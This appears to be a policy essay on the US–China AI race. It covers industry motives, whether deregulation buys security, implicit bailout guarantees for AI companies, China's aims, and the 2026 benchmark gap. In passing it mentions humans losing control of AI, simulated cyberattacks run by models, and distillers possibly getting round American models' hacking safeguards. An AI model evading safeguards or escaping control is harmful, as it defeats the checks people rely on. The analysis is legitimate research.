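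### Self-interest and sincerity

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to profit, as when a fire-alarm salesman warns about fires. The companies' motives are a good reason to check their claims about China, but don't show whether those claims are true.

Motives are also hard to infer from lobbying, because someone who sincerely believed in the race would ask for many of the same things. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay on the race to AGI. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, which it invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He may be profiting from the alarm he raised, but someone who believed the essay would make the same investments.

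The China argument is more credible when the people making it say the same thing in private, keep saying it when it costs them money, and make factual claims that survive checking. The factual claims in Altman's pitch hold up badly. Anthropic does better than most at keeping to the argument when it could lose money, because it asked for rules that would apply to itself. Senior Biden officials were consistent in private, telling Axios reporters in background conversations that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI. They had no AI products to sell, but they had taken advice from people with a stake in the industry, such as Eric Schmidt, so their sincerity does not show that they reached their view independently.

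### Whether sacrificing regulation buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests the second claim by asking whether deregulation delivers the security it promises. Abiri's name for the policy is the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country gives up safety rules now so that it can get ahead in AI, and plans to deal with the consequences once it has won. This makes sense only if three things are true:

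1. The extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow AI development enough to matter.
3. The security gained by being first outweighs the added danger from AI that nobody has regulated properly.

On the first premise, Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months, although even a short lead could matter a great deal if it came at the right moment.

Abiri responds to the second premise by arguing that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Much of the research behind this claim concerns pollution, as Abiri acknowledges in a footnote. According to the Porter hypothesis, strict environmental standards can push companies into innovations that more than repay the cost of complying. Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies in support and argues that Tesla emerged from California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles.

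This evidence doesn't transfer easily to AI. Environmental rules encourage innovation in whatever they require, so a carmaker that has to cut emissions gets better at making clean cars. By the same logic, AI safety rules should lead to better safety methods, which would be valuable, but the second premise is about how quickly companies reach new capabilities. Abiri also cites a review with a more modest finding that is easier to apply to AI, which is that environmental rules generally have only small effects on competitiveness.

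The evidence from medicine and finance also has gaps. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set it deadlines and let it charge companies fees. This shows that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one. But if the American lead in AI is only several months, as Anthropic estimates, a ten-month review could use up the whole lead.

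Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under its supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Those companies obtained authorization 40% faster than usual and attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. These figures compare two kinds of regulation, so they don't show how companies would do without any, and the companies the regulator accepted may already have been stronger. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets.

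In the most relevant case, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment. Once they had standardized the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed review in weeks. So AI rules can cause serious delay, but they don't have to. The case also weakens the complaint that regulation burdens only American companies.

Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The second premise is therefore probably true of some rules but not others. A rule requiring a company to publish a safety plan might delay it very little, while one requiring approval before every release could delay it by months.

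The third premise matters more, because a rule that slows a company down may still be worth having. The premise rests on an old argument in international relations that a country much stronger than its rivals doesn't need to fight them, and that they would be foolish to fight it. Abiri replies that AI capabilities don't stay with the country that develops them. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA model leaked and someone stole internal details of OpenAI's work. A country that relaxes its rules to go faster may therefore speed up its rivals too. Anthropic similarly warns that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the entire system of export controls, which is a reason for strict rules against theft.

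The evidence on biological weapons is less one-sided. Anthropic reported in its submission that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development, which is an argument for testing American models. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the person asking was clearly malicious. American law cannot force a Chinese company to add safeguards to a model that anyone can download, so American rules would reduce only part of this danger.

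Abiri defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the belief that every month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. The strongest objection to Abiri is that few people in the industry would state the belief that strongly. OpenAI offered voluntary testing, and Anthropic supported compulsory testing in some circumstances. Congress could reject the extreme position and still not know whether a particular rule is worth the delay it causes.

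*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts more weight on dangers between countries. The United States might lose the race, or the race might start a war. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals could each believe they would win. One might also fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines, and decide to strike first while it still could. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's attempts to find the submarines. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear alone could make governments quicker to attack. The third danger is that humans lose control of AI altogether.

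Domestic regulation would help with some of these dangers more than others. Testing models before release might catch one that humans could not control, but it would do little to reassure Beijing about its submarines. That would probably take an agreement between the two governments.

### How the framing could fulfil itself

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it could make it real. American leaders announce a race, restrict China's access to chips and refuse joint limits on AI. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, so they spend more on advanced AI and worry less about safety. The Americans then point to China's behaviour as proof that they were right.

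There is a little direct evidence for this. Samm Sacks attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism well. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

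The argument does not work in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever a country believes about its rival. But suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, because the winner might lose control of its AI. A country then does better by holding back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5) and by racing if its rival races (2 against 0), so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, the country should race when it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 20%. In a game like this, a few speeches that raise this expectation could start a race that neither country wanted.

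People who think AGI will be easy to control will see little harm in talking about a race, while people who fear losing control of it have reason to be careful. The argument against such talk is also more useful before a race than during one. If China is already racing, it will not stop just because Americans change their words.

American rhetoric cannot explain everything China has done. Beijing's 2017 plan came before most of the American campaign, and Chinese leaders also speak of rivalry in their own terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In 2025 Gao Wen, a Chinese computer scientist, called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the newspaper *People's Daily*.

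These statements count against the strongest version of the critics' first claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that says the race narrative began as "a fiction" and its stronger forms come almost exclusively from the West. American companies can hardly have invented a rivalry that Xi also describes, although wanting to lead in a technology is different from seeking permanent dominance through AGI.

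The same statements make the second claim more worrying. China's final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft, and Abiri suspects that competition with the United States was one reason. This is an inference from public documents, since outsiders can't see Beijing's internal debates. China also kept its security assessments and strict content controls. But if Abiri is right, each government has already begun to relax its rules for fear of the other.

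## The case that the framing makes AI companies too big to fail

The race framing could give AI companies an implicit guarantee without any new law or public spending. That would take six steps, each with consequences that outsiders could look for:

| Step | What should be visible if it holds |
|---|---|
| Officials call American AI leadership vital | They treat particular companies, not just the technology, as hard to replace |
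| Investors infer that government will limit their losses | Lenders cite likely support, or borrowing costs move when officials talk about rescues |
| Capital becomes cheaper | AI companies pay less to borrow than equally risky companies in other industries |
| Companies borrow and build more | They go ahead with projects that would lose money at ordinary interest rates |
| More of the economy and the state depends on them | Customers, agencies and pension funds could not easily replace them or absorb the losses |
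| The case for rescue grows stronger | Officials cite this dependence as a reason for more support, and investors become surer of it |

### Evidence for the steps

When Donald Trump launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he promised to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026, *The Great AI Grift*). He did not promise to support any particular company, which is the assurance a lender to OpenAI would need. After OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal backstop that November, David Sacks ruled out a bailout, saying, "If one fails, others will take its place" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). An official who believes this can want to beat China and still let an AI company go bankrupt. The framing creates an implicit guarantee only if investors expect officials to change their minds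 when a particular company is about to fail.

Investors have some reason to expect that. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, federal insurance covered only $250,000 per account, and nearly 90% of the bank's deposits were above the limit. Regulators guaranteed all the deposits within a weekend, after what Open Markets Institute describes as a pressure campaign by the bank's wealthy clients. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, notes that the bank wasn't on the official list of institutions whose failure could endanger the financial system. But the regulators were protecting depositors, which AI companies don't have.

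Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute with Sarah Myers West, thinks the Action Plan already comes close to a guarantee. In remarks published by the institute, Kak says the government is "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". Kak is a critic of the plan, and the nearest thing to a lender's view is a J.P. Morgan analysis from November 2025, which projected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years. According to Ramzanali, the analysts worked out how much each capital market could supply and labelled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government". They therefore saw government as a possible source of money for construction, but that doesn't mean they expected it to repay lenders after a default.

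Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $15 billion of long-term debt for years, then $49 billion in 2025. Meta's rose from nothing in 2021 to $59 billion. Companies this profitable could borrow cheaply without help, so their debts are weak evidence that lenders expect a rescue. CoreWeave is a better test because it had $14 billion of debt and only $5 billion of revenue in 2025. The price of insurance against its default had been rising by early 2026, and lenders who were sure of a rescue would have had little use for that insurance.

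There is better evidence that other companies and the public depend on AI developers. Myers West (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate Banking Committee that OpenAI had agreed to deals worth $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. All three would have reason to seek help for OpenAI if it ran short of cash. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have money in a Blue Owl fund that helps finance Meta's data centre in Louisiana. If such investments went bad, the race framing would let creditors argue that the country needs the company, which is more respectable than saying they want their money back. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* argues that the government's own purchases, especially for the military and surveillance, also help create a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail".

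Sacks has also used the size of the boom as an argument for keeping it going. A few weeks after he ruled out a bailout, he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". Open Markets Institute cites later data suggesting that AI added little to GDP in 2025. Sacks was not proposing a rescue, but his argument is the kind one would expect if growing economic dependence on AI were strengthening the case for one.

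### What a belief in rescue is worth

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much such a belief could matter. The interest rate a lender requires is roughly

r = f + pL(1 − q)

where f is the rate on a safe loan, p is the yearly chance of default, L is the share of the loan lost in a default, and q is the chance, in the lender's opinion, that government would step in and cover the loss.

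Suppose f is 4%, p is 5% and L is 60%. A lender who rules out a rescue expects to lose 3% of the loan each year (5% of 60%) and charges 7%. If the lender puts the chance of a rescue, q, at 50%, the expected loss halves and the rate falls to 5.5%. On $100 billion of debt, that belief saves the company $1.5 billion a year, although no law has passed. A data centre that returns 6% would lose money if financed at 7% but is worth building at 5.5%.

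The company gets the cheaper loan whether or not the lender has judged the odds correctly. If the lender is right, taxpayers can expect to lose the same $1.5 billion a year on average, most of it in one very bad year. If the government would never step in, the lender has charged too little and bears the loss.

A safe borrower gains much less from this belief. If its yearly chance of default is 0.5% instead of 5%, a 50% chance of rescue saves it only $150 million on the same debt. An implicit guarantee would therefore matter far more to OpenAI or CoreWeave than to Google.

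The expectation of rescue could also hide growing risk. Suppose the risky company doubles its debt, raising its chance of default to 10%, but lenders now consider it so important that they put the chance of rescue at 75%. Its interest rate would still be 5.5%. If lenders expected no rescue, the rate would have risen to 10%, and the company would probably have stopped borrowing. Moral hazard could therefore arise even if the managers never think about a bailout, because they would see only that borrowing was still cheap.

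A low interest rate doesn't prove that lenders expect a rescue. A lender who has never considered a rescue but puts the yearly chance of default at 2.5% would also charge 5.5%. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to see whether rates change after news about the government's willingness to help, while the company's business prospects stay the same.

The formula also assumes that a rescue repays the lenders in full. In 2009 the government kept General Motors and Chrysler running with federal loans while they went through quick bankruptcies and restructured their debts. Lenders who expect an AI company to be treated that way should set q low, even if they are certain the company will survive.

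### AI Now's argument

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) traces the problem to the industry's belief that bigger models are better. Building them takes so many chips, data centres and power plants that companies turn to government for help. Seven technology companies have also grown to more than 30% of the S&P 500 share index, so a failed bet on AI would hurt the whole market. This makes public investment in AI infrastructure "at best a hedge, and at worst a subsidy" for that bet. Talk of an arms race with China makes the companies look "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail", and makes demands for accountability look harmful to the nation.

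Glickman and colleagues go further and argue that the industry is building so far ahead of proven demand that it needs a guarantor, and that only the US government is big enough to be one. Yet private money has paid for most of the construction so far. According to Myers West, that money came largely from the big technology companies' own revenues for years before they began to borrow as well. A critic could reply that investors supply the money because they expect Washington to back it, but the argument would need evidence that investors expect this.

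Glickman and colleagues see a precedent in semiconductors. When Japanese chipmakers began to beat American ones on price and quality, Intel and Fairchild Semiconductor warned the Reagan administration of dire effects on the economy and national security. Three administrations responded with factory subsidies, antitrust exemptions and trade deals. A 1986 deal used the threat of sanctions to secure 20% of the Japanese market for American producers. Glickman and colleagues argue that this support let Intel monopolize the field and then stagnate, until the Trump administration took a 10% stake in the company in 2025 to shore up its finances.

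The decline of one company, Intel, is weak evidence for a general rule. Nvidia grew in the same industry under many of the same policies and became one of the most valuable companies in history. Intel's case supports the narrower point that a company can fall behind its rivals and still get help if officials think the country needs what it makes.

*Artificial Power* also objects that AI's value to the public is unproven, unlike that of carmaking or banking. That was easier to argue in June 2025, before AI models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. But if AI is more useful to the state than AI Now thought, the danger of an implicit guarantee may be greater, because the more the US government relies on a company for such discoveries, the harder it would be to let that company fail.

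### Leicht's argument

*How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, uses the British East India Company to illustrate what OpenAI has to gain. The company ran into trouble in the 1770s because of growing obligations in London and mismanagement in Bengal. Its collapse would have caused financial ruin and deprived Britain of much of its capacity to trade and govern overseas, so the government propped it up with subsidies and protective laws. The comparison fits a position OpenAI might reach better than its current one, because OpenAI has several American rivals that do similar work.

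Leicht doesn't think OpenAI's main aim is a bailout, because a company that needed one might never win back the trust of investors and the public. Appearing too big to fail is useful even without a bailout. Politicians will hesitate to withdraw support for AI if they fear being blamed for a stock market crash. Suppliers, investors and foreign governments will be more willing to sign long contracts with a company they expect to survive.

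Leicht attributes this appearance to three things: AI has driven a stock market rally that Trump takes pride in, OpenAI's deals have given many companies and governments a stake in its survival, and AI really is important to the economy and to national strength. He agrees with Sacks that needing AI doesn't directly mean needing OpenAI, but he finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail while the rest of the industry survived, because its partners would lose money and investors would lose confidence. This is a serious problem for Sacks's claim that others would take a failed company's place, because they might have the engineers but be unable to raise the money.

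Even so, Leicht doubts that a bailout would come. Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value, and OpenAI has few employees. The Open Markets Institute puts the number at roughly 4,000, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008. A crash would also weaken the strategic argument, since people would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets. Much of the money at stake is for data centres that nobody has built yet, and other companies could use the existing ones. AI is also unpopular, and a politician who rescued it might lose votes for it at the next election.

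The point about missed revenue is the weakest of these. A company can be valuable to the state and still lose money, as Lockheed did when Congress guaranteed its loans in 1971. An AI model that finds flaws in a rival's codes would be useful to an intelligence agency even if its owner couldn't pay for its data centres. The point about reusing data centres is stronger, but it depends on how quickly someone else could take them over.

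### Why supporters of the security case might worry too

Leicht accepts much of the security case. He wants American companies to stay at the frontier of AI and thinks the government should take on some of the financial risk. He worries that companies will discredit this policy by using it to get ahead of their competitors. After the backstop remarks, critics treated even unrelated OpenAI proposals that he considers sensible, such as wider tax credits for the AI supply chain, as attempts to get a bailout.

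Someone who wants to beat China also has reason to object to a loan guarantee, because repaying OpenAI's lenders would not give the country more chips or engineers. Keeping a badly run lab alive could slow American progress, because the lab would keep chips and engineers that a better American lab could use.

A guarantee would also weaken the government's power over AI companies. Officials who want these companies to guard their models against Chinese theft need to be able to punish carelessness, but a penalty large enough to hurt might bring down a company they feel obliged to save.

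People who think AGI is close would find it hardest to let a leading lab fail. If a few months could decide the race, they can hardly let the lab spend those months in bankruptcy court, and investors know it. People who care mainly about spreading American technology can be more patient, since customers may keep using a product while its maker reorganizes.

Ramzanali, who opposes bailing out AI companies, argues that if the government wants to support AI on security grounds, Congress should debate that support openly, as it did with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized semiconductor factories. Congress could then decide how much risk the public should take, a decision nobody makes when investors merely assume the government will back the companies.

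### Whether support for healthy companies is a bailout

AI Now's claim about bailouts has changed over time. In June 2025, *Artificial Power* called government support "akin to industry bailouts". AI Now's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business*, which introduces a November 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, dropped the qualification and said the government "is already bailing out the AI industry" through regulatory changes and public funds that would protect companies if private investors pulled back. In June 2026, Myers West told senators that a bailout had "arguably already begun".

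AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as government support for a company or industry "to prevent its collapse". Its examples include tax credits for data centres, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, help with sales abroad, and a federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Most of these don't fit the definition. The Three Mile Island loan went to the power company Constellation, and Microsoft was nowhere near collapse. The government's stake in Intel fits much better, but Intel is a struggling chipmaker, not a frontier AI company.

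AI Now keeps the broad range of methods that Block counted as covert bailouts but drops the requirement that the company be in distress.

The support AI Now identifies, which comes before any distress, can give a company some protection against a crash. In the worked example, a large government contract might halve the company's yearly chance of default to 2.5%. Its interest rate would then fall from 7% to 5.5%, as it would if lenders saw a 50% chance of rescue. The government might also keep paying under the contract after private customers had left, without anyone having to vote for a rescue.

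But calling contracts and tax credits "bailouts" obscures a difference between them and an implicit guarantee that matters to taxpayers. Congress can limit the cost of a contract or tax credit in advance and can end it later. An implicit guarantee has no limit, and the government would be asked to pay during a crisis, when refusing is hardest. The remedies differ too, since repealing a tax credit would not convince lenders that the government would let OpenAI fail. AI Now's usage also makes the claim of a bailout almost impossible to disprove. If ordinary government purchases count as a bailout, a company that sold to the government and went bankrupt without emergency help would still have received one.

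A more useful question is which measures make the public responsible for a company's debts. A loan guarantee does this, even if the borrower is healthy when it gets one, but faster permits don't. A July 2025 executive order encourages agencies to consider loan guarantees for data centre projects, so it is closer to a backstop than most of AI Now's examples.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more cautious than AI Now. In *Has the bailout of generative AI already begun?*, he writes that it "remains to be seen" whether government support is a first step towards a "sub rosa bailout", or secret rescue. Support for healthy companies is weak evidence of what officials would do for a failing one. If an agency bought more AI services than it needed in order to keep a supplier out of bankruptcy, that would be a bailout in the ordinary sense, even if the payment looked like any other contract.

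## Whether China is running the same race, and how long a lead lasts

How much the failure of an American AI company would hurt the United States depends partly on what China is trying to build and how far behind it is. If China were racing to build AGI and were only a few months behind, an interruption at OpenAI could help it catch up. Protecting a particular lab would matter less if China mainly wanted more productive factories, or if leads in AI disappeared within months anyway.

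### China's stated aims

Public evidence makes it plausible that China is racing to build AGI. Xi Jinping's 2018 call to take the "high ground" in AI is consistent with such a race. According to Transformer, the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

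But exploring paths is a cautious commitment. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than superhuman ability. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread a technology through many industries, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should become self-reliant in AI and stress applications.

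The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that thinks of AI like electricity gains little from having it six months before anyone else. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks Chinese leaders see it this way. He thinks the Communist Party asks, much as it did six years ago, what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He warns that American policymakers who assume a race to AGI have an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities.

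China's published plans are weak evidence about its secret ones, since a government would keep a Manhattan Project for AGI secret. Beijing's use of its chips is better evidence. Transformer finds no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI at scale would require. Such a move would be hard to hide completely, because companies that gave up their chips would probably release fewer models.

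The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with "little or no links to China's military". But OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian companies too, and a model that can find software flaws is useful to an army no matter who built it.

Chinese companies also give away some of their best models. On November 4, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A government that expected such a model to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let a company give it to Americans. However, a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to give its models away, so a better test will be whether Chinese companies still do this if one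 of their models takes the lead. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report about a document attributed to DeepSeek. The document would sort models into three release tiers based on how they compare with the world's best. Withholding models because they were ahead would look much more like a race for lasting dominance.

### Preference or a shortage of chips

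Chinese developers might concentrate on applications by choice or because they lack the resources to do anything else. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes them as racing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", and attributes this both to the constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, gives more weight to circumstances. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to rely entirely on ever-larger models. China does have a strong industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data, which suit a strategy of spreading AI widely.

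Some of the difference comes from scientific opinion. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Researchers could hold this view even with plenty of chips, but a shortage makes it easier to hold.

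Money may be becoming less of an obstacle for Chinese AI companies. Transformer points out that Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, had raised only about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the company's market value rose from $7 billion at its January share offering to about $65 billion in July. It plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so investors seem willing to pay for distant prospects in China as well as in America.

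Chips are harder to get. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model, expected that month, until 2027, and could stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer. If the report is right, at least two Chinese companies want to build stronger models faster than their access to chips allows. That fits the earlier reports of Alibaba and ByteDance training on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

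China's leading companies seem to be competing to build frontier models, while its government is mostly racing to spread the use of AI. Beijing could still decide to join the frontier race. If Chinese companies had more chips, the way they used them would help show how much of China's focus on applications is a choice. Using the extra chips mainly to serve customers would suggest that it is. If most went into much larger training runs, then the shortage was probably holding the companies back, and export controls were restraining a race that would otherwise have happened. An order from Beijing to pool the companies' chips would be the clearest sign that the state had joined the frontier race.

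### The gap in late 2026

In November 2026, the best American model was 19 points ahead of the best downloadable Chinese one on the Intelligence Index, a widely used measure from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 when the company introduced the current version of the index on October 27. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

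Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, are well ahead of Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a little above that. If any one of the three closed tomorrow, the United States would still lead by at least 14 points on this index. This weakens the argument that national security requires rescuing a particular lab, although Leicht's point about lost investor confidence would still apply.

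The size of the lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on the version of its index then in use, against 60 for Anthropic's best public model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had "reset the AI race overnight". Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the model-ranking site Arena, said that Chinese open models might be only two to three months behind, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, which was relaying American coverage. An unnamed Anthropic executive had put the lead at 6 to 12 months that week.

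In October the lead seemed to shrink and then grow within days. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's old index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests, and the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12.

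One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on, even by accident. Another is that the new index added scientific research tasks, at which Kimi is weak. Franzen reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 on these tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3. The tasks count for 15% of the index, so a difference of that size would account for nearly 4 of the 12 points.

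Government testers measure the gap in months by finding which older American model a Chinese model matches. In an April 2026 test, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and that in cyber tasks it matched an Anthropic model only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind in cyber, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

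These figures depend on the tests too. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but a test this easy for both models can't show which is better. On a private CAISI test that required models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78%. Gilad Abiri argued in 2025 that leads don't last, using a public comparison in which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Some of that gap may have closed because the tests had become too easy.

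A model can also rank close to the best models but be far less capable. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models ran code of their own choosing on the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. These results were preliminary and covered only cyber skills. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one try out of ten, so an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need the best model.

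The 2026 measurements put leading Chinese models roughly three to eight months behind American ones. The low end comes from EconoTimes, which reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a score first set by an American model on another Artificial Analysis index. All of these comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, so the American lead may be longer than measured, unless Chinese labs are also withholding stronger models.

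### Distillation

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can give a company some of the stronger model's skill without repeating all the research behind it.

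Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

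Both sides of the argument about leads can use the accusation of copying. If it is true, an American company starts to lose its lead as soon as it sells access to a new model, so a lead won by hurrying won't last long. But a company that depends on copying may stay close behind without being able to pass, and it would fall further back if American companies found a way to cut it off. China would then be less capable on its own than the small gap suggests.

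Kimi K3's poor results in cyber tests might reflect this dependence, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. Safeguards in the public versions of American models block many requests for help with hacking, so a developer copying them would have fewer good answers to learn from. If so, these safeguards have also protected the American lead, even though safety measures are usually assumed to slow AI development.

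However, the weakness may not have lasted. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64 on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, up from 41 for Kimi K3 three months earlier. Either Moonshot found a way around the safeguards or it improved the model on its own.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls the tendency of open models to catch up within months a "rubber-band dynamic", and thinks its future depends on whether companies can stop others from copying their models. A successful crackdown on copying would show whether China can keep up by itself, because Chinese models would stay four to seven months behind if it can and fall steadily further behind if it depends on access to American ones.

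### Whether a few months could be decisive

A short lead weakens the case for giving up safety rules. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a testing requirement would shorten that lead by two months. Without the requirement, American companies would have each new capability two months earlier, but a Chinese lab would still match it before long. Two months would rarely make much difference to an army, which may need years to buy equipment and retrain its people. The country would also face whatever dangers the tests would have caught, and those dangers would remain after China caught up.

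This calculation assumes that a month is always worth about the same, which may not be true if AI starts to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could do this by writing better AI software, helping design better chips and helping factories make more of them. They say AI companies' widespread use of AI to write code is arguably an early stage of this.

Suppose both countries follow the same path, with China six months behind, and research becomes ten times as fast once a country's AI reaches a certain level. The United States gets there first. Over the next six months it makes progress that would have taken five years at the old speed, while China makes six months' worth and reaches the point where the United States began to accelerate. China is still six months behind on the calendar, but those six months now contain five years of progress. If the United States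 had paused for two months during that period to run a safety test, it would have given up progress that took 20 months at the old speed.

These assumptions make the case for speed much stronger, but they also strengthen the case for testing, because a mistake could go through five years' worth of development before anyone noticed it. Even if they agreed on the length of the lead, people who mainly fear China would still want to reach the acceleration first, while those who mainly fear losing control of AI would want to be most careful just before it begins.

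There are also reasons to doubt that the gap would widen so much. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power. Others argue that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and a stolen model that was good at AI research would speed up the thief's progress just as much. An American company could stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it for internal use, but it would then have nothing new to sell. That would be difficult for a company with large debts, so borrowing to fund faster progress may also force companies to release models that rivals can copy.

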